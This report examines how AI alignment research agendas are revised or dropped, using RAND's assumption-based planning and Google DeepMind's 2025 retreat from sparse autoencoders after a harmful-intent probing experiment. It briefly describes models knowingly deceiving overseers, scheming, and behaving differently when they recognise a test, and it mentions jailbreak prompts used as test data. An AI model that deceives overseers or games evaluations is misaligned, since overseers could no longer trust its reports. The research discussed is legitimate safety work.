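# When alignment research agendas are revised or dropped: failed assumptions, warning signs and stopping rules

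## How plans name their assumptions and the signs that they are failing

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, including systems that may come to exceed human abilities. It aims to prevent misalignment, which Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. One of the plan's examples is a system that confidently gives its overseers an answer it knows is wrong, but which is good enough to survive their scrutiny. Researchers pursue alignment through research agendas, which are programmes of related projects that share one account of how the work would make advanced AI safer. One agenda may aim to read what goes on inside a model, while another may aim to break hard questions into parts that people can check.

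Most agendas are long-term bets, because the systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. Work on them has to begin before anyone has clear evidence of what they will be able to do, which Shah and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Progress is also harder to measure than in capabilities work, where a team can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), explains that alignment researchers have no such loop. They want to know whether a deployed model will take a misaligned action, but nobody can safely give a powerful system the means to do serious harm in order to find out. Researchers instead use proxies such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activations, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and experiments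 on weaker models, and someone must then judge what the results imply about deployment. This is true even of failures that are relatively easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures chosen partly because benchmarks or automated audits can score them, and still describes those scores as "only proxies for deployment misalignment".

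Other sciences also make long-term bets, and correct the bad ones by running more experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light, and gave it up because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on this kind of correction, since an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect no large jumps in capability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, so they expect to test their approach on each generation of models and catch flawed assumptions as they appear. The two groups disagree about how much researchers can learn about future models from current ones. On either view, an agenda can run for years without a result that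 plainly refutes it, so the people working on it need some other way to notice that its assumptions have become doubtful.

### Assumption-based planning

Military planners faced a similar difficulty at the end of the Cold War. In an exercise called Army 21, the US Army had tried to work out what its doctrine should look like up to 30 years ahead, using the usual method of extending current trends to a most likely future. That method works badly when no single future is very likely, and after the Soviet collapse, none was, even in the near term. RAND, a non-profit research institute, developed an alternative for the Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets it out in five steps. Planners start with an existing plan and work back to the beliefs it depends on.

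The first step is to identify the important assumptions. An assumption here is any assertion about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. It is important only if its negation would force significant changes in the plan. The Army, for example, assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and had spent a good deal of money preparing for this. That assumption does not count as important, because the Army would operate the same way if it fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective does count, because the whole concept of operations relied on them. Dewar's later book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing", which is harder to misread.

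Many load-bearing assumptions are never written down. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Among the examples it published, only the implicit ones arguably met the test of importance. RAND's page for the book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) says that unwelcome surprises often go back to an assumption that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

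The next step is to find the vulnerable assumptions, which are those that some plausible event within the planning period would make fail. Planners are meant to list events that could happen, without predicting which ones will. For Army 21, RAND asked a panel of experts (16 started, 14 finished) to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and knew only that no major nuclear war had taken place. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before describing the Army's role in it. One question was whether the United Nations had become a cohesive body with enough military strength to enforce sanctions. Such questions showed which changes the experts considered possible, and the team then looked for the assumptions those changes would break.

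The third step is to define signposts. A signpost, according to Dewar and colleagues, is "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". To be clear in this sense, the indication must be unambiguous and genuine. An enemy's false message, for example, is not genuine because it is meant to mislead. RAND expected ambiguity to give planners more trouble than deceit, and two of the Army's imagined futures show why.

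In one future, the spread of new weapons technology has made American long-range weapons ineffective. Here the signposts are fairly clear. Countermeasures to precision guidance and stealth leave visible traces: somebody demonstrates the technology, somebody puts a working system into service, other countries acquire it. Engineers know roughly how long it takes to get from a demonstration to a system in the field, so the traces even come with an approximate timetable. (Surprise is still possible. The anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War are RAND's example.)

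In the other future, the United Nations has taken over from the United States as the world's policeman. The signs would be genuine, since no one has much reason to fake a peacekeeping mission, but they would be hard to interpret. According to Dewar and colleagues, one UN intervention would not be enough to confirm the change, and neither would interventions in three of the next four conflicts or even all of the next seven. Planners must weigh the cases where the UN steps in instead of the United States against the cases on the other side, and at some point decide that they have enough evidence. The workshop that studied this future tried hard to find a single incident that would show it had arrived, but failed.

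Evidence about an alignment agenda will often be inconclusive. One disappointing experiment supports a doubt, but a team can usually point to a more encouraging result or to a fault in the set-up. Researchers also can't assume that a result reflects what the test is meant to measure. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an automated researcher that stores a test for scheming (covert pursuit of a hidden goal) in a file named scheming_test.py. The name tips off the model under test, so a good score would be very weak evidence that the model isn't scheming.

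The last two steps produce shaping actions and hedging actions. An organisation takes a shaping action now to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if planners would prefer that. A hedging action prepares the organisation for the assumption's failure. Dewar explains the difference with an unreliable car that its owner needs to drive to a restaurant on Friday. Taking the car to the garage is shaping, and asking whether a neighbour's car would be available is hedging. Hedging takes more work because planners have to imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there. It can also undermine shaping. For example, someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce to prevent an attack, but backing away to gain a head start may provoke one.

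Shah and colleagues give an example of a hedge in alignment research, though they do not use RAND's terms. They grant that some other research might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that it will be ready in time, given that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They therefore concentrate on techniques that developers could add quickly to current training methods. This is a hedge because it leaves developers better prepared if time turns out to be short, but does not give them more time.

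To decide when an organisation should take such actions, Dewar and colleagues have planners estimate how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning a signpost would give, and how long the action would take to have its effect. If the warning is long enough, the organisation can wait for the signpost before acting. If the warning is too short or there is none, and the action is slow, the organisation should consider acting straight away. A signpost that appears only after the assumption has failed may be of little use, even if it is clear.

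There is little evidence that organisations which plan in this way do better. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can "prove" a planning method, and propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar later admitted that the number of surprises prevented is difficult to measure directly. The lack of evidence matters less for reading the history of a research agenda than for choosing a planning method, because the five steps still separate things that people tend to mix together when they explain why they changed plans: what they believed, what could have proved them wrong, what they saw, and what they did about it.

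### The Shell gas platform

Dewar and colleagues retell a non-military case from Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991). The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a platform, costing several billion dollars, to extract natural gas from the Troll field off Norway. The project assumed, among other things, that the price of gas would stay where it had been for nearly ten years. This assumption was load-bearing because cheaper gas would have undercut the case for building.

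The vulnerability was political. European countries had informally agreed to let the Soviet Union supply no more than 35 percent of their gas and oil markets. If Soviet relations with the NATO countries improved, the Europeans might drop the limit, cheap Soviet gas would come in, and prices could fall steeply.

Shell's planners therefore needed signposts of a thaw. They thought the Soviet leadership could not loosen its control without some justification like Lenin's New Economic Policy of the 1920s, and they wrote a scenario, the "Greening of Russia", in which this happened. They then listed people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev among several politicians and Abel Aganbegyan among the economists. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. RAND presents this as the kind of single, recognisable event that the peacekeeping workshop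 had looked for but not found.

The case is a weaker example of shaping actions. Dewar and colleagues report none aimed at the price of natural gas, such as lobbying European governments to keep the 35 percent limit. They do credit Shell with a shaping action for a related assumption, that oil prices would stay high. The company began research on a cleaner, high-performance gasoline that it could sell at a premium if ordinary gasoline became cheap.

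The hedging actions are better documented. Shell made an extra effort to cut the cost of the platform, to help the project survive a lower gas price. It also declined to overinvest in new oil fields or to buy other oil companies at the high prices its competitors were paying. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

This example illustrates the idea well, but it is rather weak evidence. Schwartz published his account six years after Gorbachev came to power, when everyone knew which name on the list had mattered. He gives no specifics on whether Shell carried out the responses it had prepared for the scenario, and Dewar and colleagues presume that it did. Their retelling also includes no pre-1985 statement of what Shell would do about the platform if the signpost appeared.

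### Signposts, milestones and abandonment criteria

Accounts of research programmes often confuse milestones, signposts and abandonment criteria, and the platform example helps to distinguish them. A milestone marks progress on the plan. Shell's engineers could have met every milestone, on time and within budget, while a political thaw in Moscow removed the reason for building the platform. A signpost is evidence about an assumption, whatever the state of the work, and Aganbegyan's move to Moscow was one. An abandonment criterion is a commitment to act, such as a board resolution to cancel the platform if gas stayed below a stated price for a year.

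One event can have more than one of these roles. If a research team aims to make a technique work on a large model by December and fails, it has missed a milestone, and it may also have learned something about its assumption that the technique scales. It has met an abandonment criterion only if it said beforehand that it would stop if this happened.

The 1993 definition of a signpost contains no commitment of this kind. In Dewar's later book, management has to act or plan again when it detects a signpost, but what it should do remains open. Climate adaptation planners have gone further. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the signpost, which is the information to track, from the "trigger", a critical value of the signpost at which planners carry out an action specified beforehand. An abandonment criterion is a trigger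 whose action is to stop or cut back.

Good signposts are hard to choose. Raso and colleagues treat a signpost's informativeness as the product of its relevance (how closely the quantity tracks the uncertainty that matters) and its observability (how well the available data reveal that quantity). Suppose a flood defence depends on the size of the flood that comes once in 100 years. Tracking that flood directly would be most relevant, but such floods are so rare that a change would probably go unnoticed for too long. An analyst can instead track a high percentile of each year's peak flow over a 30-year window, which is less relevant but easier to observe. Alignment researchers face a sharper version of this trade-off, because they want to know how a future system will behave but can only observe today's models, and the relevance of those models' scores is open to dispute.

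Raso and colleagues also warn against signposts that depend heavily on one another, because their agreement gives a false sense of confirmation. Bowkis and colleagues have the same worry about safety research, where separate results may share assumptions and methods, and therefore errors. Five experiments that agree may then provide little more evidence than one.

The threshold is also hard to set. A strict one may end good work because of one noisy result, and a lax one may never take effect. The usual reason for setting it in advance is that people tend to put more into a failing plan because they chose it, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment.

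In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues name five core assumptions: that AI development will continue within the current paradigm, that capabilities will not stop at the human level, that timelines are uncertain, that AI may accelerate its own development, and that progress will be roughly continuous. They also describe what would prove the first one false. Progress might stall, in which case much of their research would lose relevance but the danger would also recede. Or a new paradigm might replace the current one, and they would need to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. In RAND's terms, this is an unusually open statement of load-bearing assumptions and, for one of them, of its vulnerabilities. But the discussion of that assumption sets no trigger for revising the plan. It gives no rate of progress that would count as a stall, and no date or market share at which a rival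 method would count as a new paradigm.

### Grading what a group said beforehand

When a group drops an agenda it normally explains why, and the explanation may be entirely honest. It is still an explanation by people who already know the result. What the group had published before the results came in, about what would count as success or failure, is its advance record, and the record can be more or less specific. Four grades cover the range:

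- An explicit threshold or date. The group named a score, a result or a deadline, and an outsider could check whether it had come about.
- A stated goal without a threshold. Readers could tell what the work was meant to achieve, but not how far it could fall short before the group would give it up.
- A general rule for dropping ideas. The group had published a principle for discarding or rethinking proposals, without applying it to the agenda in question.
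- Nothing found in public.

Google DeepMind is ready to reconsider its plan as a whole after a paradigm shift, but this general rule gives little guidance on when any single project within the plan should end.

A statement counts toward a grade only if the group made it before the results came in, so a frank retrospective does not raise the grade. A high grade also does not mean that the group decided well. A team can set a threshold in the wrong place or ignore a sensible one, and a team that never set one can still stop at the right time. Each case below ends with its grade and the evidence for it.

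The lowest grade, "Nothing found in public", describes only the published record. Research groups have internal plans, budget reviews and conversations that outsiders never see, and a team may well have agreed privately on a point at which it would stop.

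## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders and its decision of March 2025

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although the company's safety plan has no rule for ending a single project. The team tries to explain a neural network's outputs by working out what happens inside the network. Through 2024 it had put much of its effort into SAEs, which break a model's internal activity into parts that a person might understand. It then tried SAEs on a practical task, and a much simpler method worked better.

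### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpreting these numbers one at a time, by looking for the text that makes each one large, often fails because a single number tends to be large for several unrelated concepts.

One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model with n numbers per token stores far more than n concepts, each as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all n numbers. So many directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another a little. The model can tolerate this because only a few concepts are active at a time. If the hypothesis is right, the n activations for a token are roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and researchers need a way to recover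 that dictionary.

An SAE tries to learn the dictionary without any labels. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it as a pair of functions. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

The first function, the encoder, takes the activations x and computes a strength for each of M units, where M is much larger than n. Researchers usually call these units "latents" or "features". The function σ sets low values to zero, so most units are off. The second function, the decoder, multiplies each active unit's direction (a column of D) by its strength and adds the results to produce a reconstruction x̂.

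Training adjusts E, D, b and c, over billions of tokens, to make this loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the number of active units multiplied by a constant λ. Without the penalty, an SAE could rebuild the activations from many units that have no particular meaning. The penalty forces it to use only a few, which researchers hope will represent the concepts the model uses. A larger λ gives fewer active units but a worse reconstruction.

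Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the strengths instead of the count, because a count gives the training process no gradient. This penalty made the SAEs underestimate the strengths, an effect called shrinkage. For example, if there is one unit with a true strength of 1, and λ is 1, the SAE minimises (1 − f)² + f. This is smallest at f = ½, so the SAE records half the true strength, even though f = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. Much of the DeepMind team's work in 2024 went into removing faults like this one. Its "Gated" SAEs determine which units are on separately from how strong they are. Its later "JumpReLU" SAEs give each unit its own threshold, set values below it to zero, and leave values above it unchanged.

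Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), if the method succeeded, could help researchers detect and fix hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour, and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. The team released *Gemma Scope*, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million units in total. Training it took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The plan depended on the assumption that these units would match the model's own concepts closely enough for such uses.

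### What the team could learn from its 2024 measures

In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Neither goal included a use that SAEs should turn out to have.

The team's papers measured progress in the same spirit. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gated SAEs with the standard kind on two numbers. One, called L0, is the average number of active units. The other, "loss recovered", measures how well the language model still predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstruction:

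loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0. Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active units to reach a comparable score. Three months later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that JumpReLU SAEs were more faithful than Gated SAEs at any given level of sparsity, and at least as faithful as the best rival design.

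These results are improvements, but they compare one SAE with another. A team can keep improving the trade-off for years without learning whether any SAE is good enough to be useful. In its December 2025 retrospective, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team acknowledged that perfect reconstruction would have been informative but was never realistic, and that nobody knew what a smaller but nonzero error implied about what SAEs could do. The team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew attention to SAEs.

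In the terms Raso and colleagues use for signposts, reconstruction error was easy to observe but of doubtful relevance. Each better score was a milestone but not a signpost, because the team could not have said which score would make the assumption more doubtful.

The team also tested whether people could make sense of the units. For the JumpReLU paper, five raters judged 405 units without knowing which design each one came from, and found the three designs about equally interpretable. The team also had a language model explain each unit and then predict its activity from that explanation. An SAE with random, untrained weights did much worse on this automated test, but its average score was still clearly above zero. A high average can also be misleading. In 2025 the team described an imaginary SAE in which a small group of meaningless units does all the reconstruction, while a huge number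 of others each respond to one pair of words. Its average score would be excellent because most of its units would be easy to explain.

The researchers knew this at the time. The Gated SAE paper calls its metrics "imperfect proxies", and *Gemma Scope* notes that the field had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues wrote in *Jumping Ahead* that it was unclear how well their interpretability measures tracked what makes an SAE useful in practice, and they asked for tests more directly related to practical tasks.

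The team had run at least one such test by then. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes an early attempt at steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a theme. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, a single SAE unit for anger improved on an existing steering vector, but the results for a wedding theme were mixed. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed the use of SAEs on real-world tasks "compared to fair baselines" as an open problem. Their first example was detecting or fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The team later ran a similar experiment.

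### The harmful-intent experiment

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported the experiment in a March 2025 post, argued that if SAEs were one day going to help with ambitious tasks, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already enable researchers to do something new. The team therefore wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to other people and could be described without mentioning interpretability. They would have been encouraged even if an SAE only came close to the baseline, as long as it worked in a really different way, and a failure would still leave a test for later SAEs.

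The researchers chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a model with about nine billion parameters. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model complied.

The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations using weights learned from labelled examples. A high sum suggests harmful intent. Researchers also call this a dense probe because it can use every activation. An SAE probe instead passes the activations through the SAE and uses only one of the resulting units, or a small number k of them.

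Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to have an advantage out of distribution, meaning on prompts that differ systematically from the training data. They did not expect one on prompts like those in the training data, because a linear probe is built from labels for exactly this purpose and an SAE is not. A dense probe can easily pick up accidental patterns, such as a punctuation habit that happens to accompany harmful prompts in one dataset. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would have a unit or a small cluster of units for each. A probe limited to a few units should then find those concepts and ignore the accidental patterns.

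To test this, the team trained its probes on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and ordinary, harmless instructions from Alpaca. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources and included harmless prompts that look toxic enough for models to refuse them by mistake. The team also disguised many of the prompts. It added jailbreaks to harmful requests, using four in training (three role-plays or personas and one string of characters designed to defeat safety training) and holding back two others for the final test. It made other prompts harmless by changing what they asked for, so that a probe relying only on alarming words would misclassify them. In training, for instance, the user might ask only how many words an alarming text contained, while in the held-out set the model had to repeat such a text in capitals or suggest synonyms.

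The team had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same distribution, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. It read the activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, at layer 20 of the model's 42 layers.

Smith and colleagues evaluated the linear probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A probe gives each prompt a score, and prompts above a chosen cut-off count as harmful. The curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged at every cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

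The linear probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. This surprised the team, which had thought the task was hard.

A probe on a single SAE unit was much worse and could not even fit the training data. With about 20 units, SAE probes fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse out of distribution, where the team had predicted they would do best. Smith and colleagues report this shortfall in both their summary and their detailed results, but its size is less clear. They call the performance "distinctly worse" in the summary, but write in the detailed results that five or more units largely closed the gap.

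One explanation for the disappointing first results was that the SAEs were not good enough. The team had trained the *Gemma Scope* SAEs on ordinary text, so the SAEs might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversation. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and finetuned the existing ones, training them a little further. Both methods helped by about the same amount, and several variations made no clear difference. Finetuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe, although the best single unit came close to the probe in some cases.

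They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Such a probe can use everything the reconstruction preserves, so any drop in its performance suggests that the SAE lost relevant information.

| | Training | Same distribution, new prompts | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of linear probe on original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
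| Drop when probing the reconstruction, original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop when probing the reconstruction, finetuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these drops are also in AUROC, the original SAE lowers the out-of-distribution score to roughly 0.95. The probe would then rank about one pair of prompts in 20 incorrectly, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary linear probe. The same SAE lost almost nothing on familiar prompts. The standard measures of 2024 were averages over ordinary data, so a team that looked only at them could easily have missed the problem.

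The choice of task still limits this result. The linear-probe baseline scored 0.999, so the experiment could show that SAEs were worse or about as good, but it could hardly have shown that they were better.

### Was the test fair to an unsupervised method?

One reader who commented on Smith and colleagues' post thought the comparison was unfair to SAEs. SAEs are appealing because they may find the concepts a model really uses, whatever those are, but in this experiment the researchers started with a human concept and tried to detect it. The reader argued that a linear probe is close to ideal for that task when the labelled data is clean, whereas an SAE probe works from a lossy copy of the same activations.

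The reader gave the example of a model that has no concept of harmful intent but has one of "schmarmful" intent, an invented concept that matches the human one almost all the time. An SAE that found this concept would have worked perfectly but would still do worse than a probe fitted to the human labels. A fairer test would use SAEs to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

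The objection's central point holds. The experiment is good evidence that these SAEs were a poor choice for detecting harmful intent, but much weaker evidence that they had failed to find the model's own concepts. Part of the objection fails, however, because the thresholds in an SAE's encoder make it nonlinear, so a probe on its units can in principle draw distinctions that a linear probe cannot. The team had also allowed for the advantage of labels by limiting its prediction to unfamiliar prompts.

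Smith and colleagues acknowledged this uncertainty and gave several explanations, each of which could be partly true. Harmful intent might not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could not represent it with a few units. Or the concepts might be simple, but the SAE might have learned them badly or missed some. Or the SAE might also have units for the accidental patterns, in which case using only a few units would not protect against picking the wrong ones. Better training could fix some of these faults, but others would count against the whole method. The team wrote that it had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution.

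### A useful result on faulty data

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its datasets. In an early version of the experiment, one of the SAE units that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, because every harmful example was an instruction. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team found other differences of this kind, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and gave the two datasets the same formatting.

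This complicates the comparison, because the linear probes were also trained on the cleaned data. Without the SAEs, the probes would presumably have learned some of the accidental patterns and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team doubted that it would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless it had read the data by hand.

But SAEs may not have been necessary to find these faults. In a parallel study, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones by checking which passages of ordinary text most strongly activated a linear probe. Smith and colleagues thought this would have worked for them too. Still, the episode showed an advantage of unsupervised methods, since the SAE picked out question marks without anyone specifying them in advance.

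### Other results from the same period

The DeepMind team also drew on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who had studied the same question over a wide range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni's group found that sparse SAE probes seldom beat the baselines, except when many of the labels were wrong and possibly when there was very little data. SAE probes also did better on simple datasets for which the SAE happened to have one highly relevant unit, and worse on subtle ones.

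Kantamneni and colleagues found a single SAE unit that predicted whether sentences in one dataset were grammatical about as well as the dataset's official labels did, because so many of the labels were wrong. This result is useful for checking whether a dataset is reliable, but it is a less obvious reason to use SAEs for monitoring a model.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biological misuse. They took each unit's highest value anywhere in the prompt before training their classifier, which made it sensitive to evidence scattered through the text. The DeepMind team tried the same method but gained little, and suspected that Gemma had already gathered the relevant information at the token marking the end of the user's turn. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the highest value could help SAE probes against a probe on a single token,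 but not consistently against a probe that can attend to the whole prompt. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had meanwhile found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

The other negative results came from different uses of SAEs. Wu and colleagues reported poor results for steering in a benchmark called AxBench. Farrell and colleagues reported poor results for unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, and other researchers later turned their set-up into a standard test for new SAEs. An SAE could fail to detect harmful intent for reasons peculiar to that task, such as harmful intent not being a natural concept for Gemma, but those reasons would not explain the poor results for steering and unlearning.

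SAEs also had some successes. Karvonen and colleagues found an application in which SAEs compared well with baselines, but Smith and colleagues considered most such examples niche or contrived. Some involved concepts as simple as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used for searching text). Smith and colleagues saw more promise in unlearning for image-generating models, in auditing models for hidden problems, and in suggesting hypotheses about labelled collections of text. In later work by Nguyen and colleagues, cited in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, SAEs seemed better than the alternatives for detecting personal information, though they did worse when the data was only in English.

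### How the team reached its decision

Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on". They pivoted because of the accumulated pattern of failures. They did not treat any one failure as strong evidence, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs best. But they argued that if the technique were a great step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases in which SAEs beat simpler methods.

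Neel Nanda, one of the team's leaders, gave a similar account in a public exchange after the post came out. He said that several attempts at practical tasks had failed, and that the few successes seemed contrived or involved discovering unexpected patterns. The method had also shown faults: some SAEs merged separate concepts into one unit, some units did not respond to cases they should have covered, sometimes because a more specific unit responded instead, and some concepts were missing. Nanda added that team members disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent experiment, which he called the "more emotionally salient" part of the evidence.

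Smith and colleagues thought that the effort going into SAEs made most sense if SAEs were likely to transform the rest of interpretability. They no longer believed this, so they gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the whole field had invested too much in it. SAEs could still be useful as one tool among several, but that did not warrant a large share of the field's effort.

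The team planned to keep using SAEs, especially to explore puzzling behaviour in models, and did not say that SAEs were useless or that other people should stop working on them. They made no confident prediction about future SAEs, because it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, where a fairly small change to the training loss seemed to have made substantial progress on two of the known faults. They advised people still working on SAEs to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more time finding out why SAEs fall short on practical tasks.

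Smith and colleagues said they could imagine returning to SAEs if they found a research direction that seemed particularly important and tractable, or if there were significant progress on some of the method's core problems. Neither condition includes a number or a date, so team members who disagreed about returning could both cite the same conditions. The team could have used the harmful-intent task to set a more precise condition, that a new SAE match the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, but did not.

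### Marks's objection

The most detailed criticism came from Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher and first author of a 2024 paper that used SAEs to trace and edit a model's internal mechanisms. In the same exchange, Nanda had argued that one early hope was that SAEs would break activations down into concepts crisply and ideally completely, and that SAEs which did this should have done better on the task. Marks disagreed, saying that even if an SAE had captured every concept in the model perfectly, he would not necessarily expect a probe on a few of its units to generalise much better than an ordinary probe.

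In his view, the experiment tested a different hypothesis, that a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts. This might have been true, and he was glad the team had checked, but it is not a claim about SAEs, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether SAEs work as intended. The team's own second thoughts about what an ideal SAE would achieve support his argument.

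Nanda answered that SAEs need a practical justification. People want to detect harmful intent, he argued, and if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have been content with a result slightly below the baseline, but he took the larger gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAEs were bad.

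The two were partly answering different questions. Nanda's argument is a good reason to put less work into SAEs if harmful intent is typical of the tasks that matter. It does not show that the SAEs missed a concept the model had, because one of his two explanations is that the model had no such concept.

Marks also thought the team was drawing too narrow a lesson. He did not count a linear probe used only as a classifier as interpretability, because it does not help anyone understand the model. He therefore argued that when such a method beats SAEs, people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, though he accepted that faults such as poor reconstruction count against SAEs in particular. Arthur Conmy, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had moved towards other work with models' internals and evaluations.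 He still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them.

Marks described a test that he would consider fair, in which a person looks through the SAE's units and decides, from what they seem to mean, which ones a classifier may use. This could help when researchers know that their data contains a misleading pattern but have no labelled examples to separate it from the real one. He also had in mind the harder case of distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer its human overseer believes. Both produce the same output whenever the overseer is right, so suitable data may be hard to collect. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up much in practice if people put real effort into creating the data.

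The DeepMind experiment came close to this test but did not run it. The team used its understanding of SAE units to find misleading patterns, but then removed those patterns from the data, which helped the linear probe as much as the SAE. The team could also assemble thousands of labelled examples of harmful intent. The results are therefore most informative about tasks with good labels, and they leave Marks's harder case largely unresolved.

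### The advance record

The team's advance record earns the second grade, a stated goal without a threshold. Seven months before the decision, Lieberum and colleagues said publicly that they hoped SAEs would make progress on detecting jailbreaks, judged against fair baselines. They did not say how poor the results would have to be for the team to cut back its work. The prediction that sparse probes would generalise better is more specific, but it does not raise the grade because the team published it only in the March 2025 post, alongside the results that contradicted it.

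## Why interpretability groups drew different conclusions from the same results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By December it had also given up the larger goal behind that work, which was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, recovering the whole algorithm a network has learned in terms people can follow. Under its new approach, which it calls "pragmatic interpretability", researchers pick a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and use whatever technique works on it, even one that doesn't involve examining the model's internals. Other groups had seen the same disappointing results with SAEs and carried on. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal within days, and Anthropic was still using SAEs to audit its new models.

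### Why the team changed its goal

Neel Nanda, who runs the team, gradually changed his view of the field. By July 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, it had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

One reason for the pivot was that newer models clearly showed behaviours that worry safety researchers, which made it possible to work on these problems directly. For example, these models behaved differently when they recognised a test. Before 2025, researchers had theorised that this might happen, but had observed little more than models remarking in passing that a prompt looked like a test.

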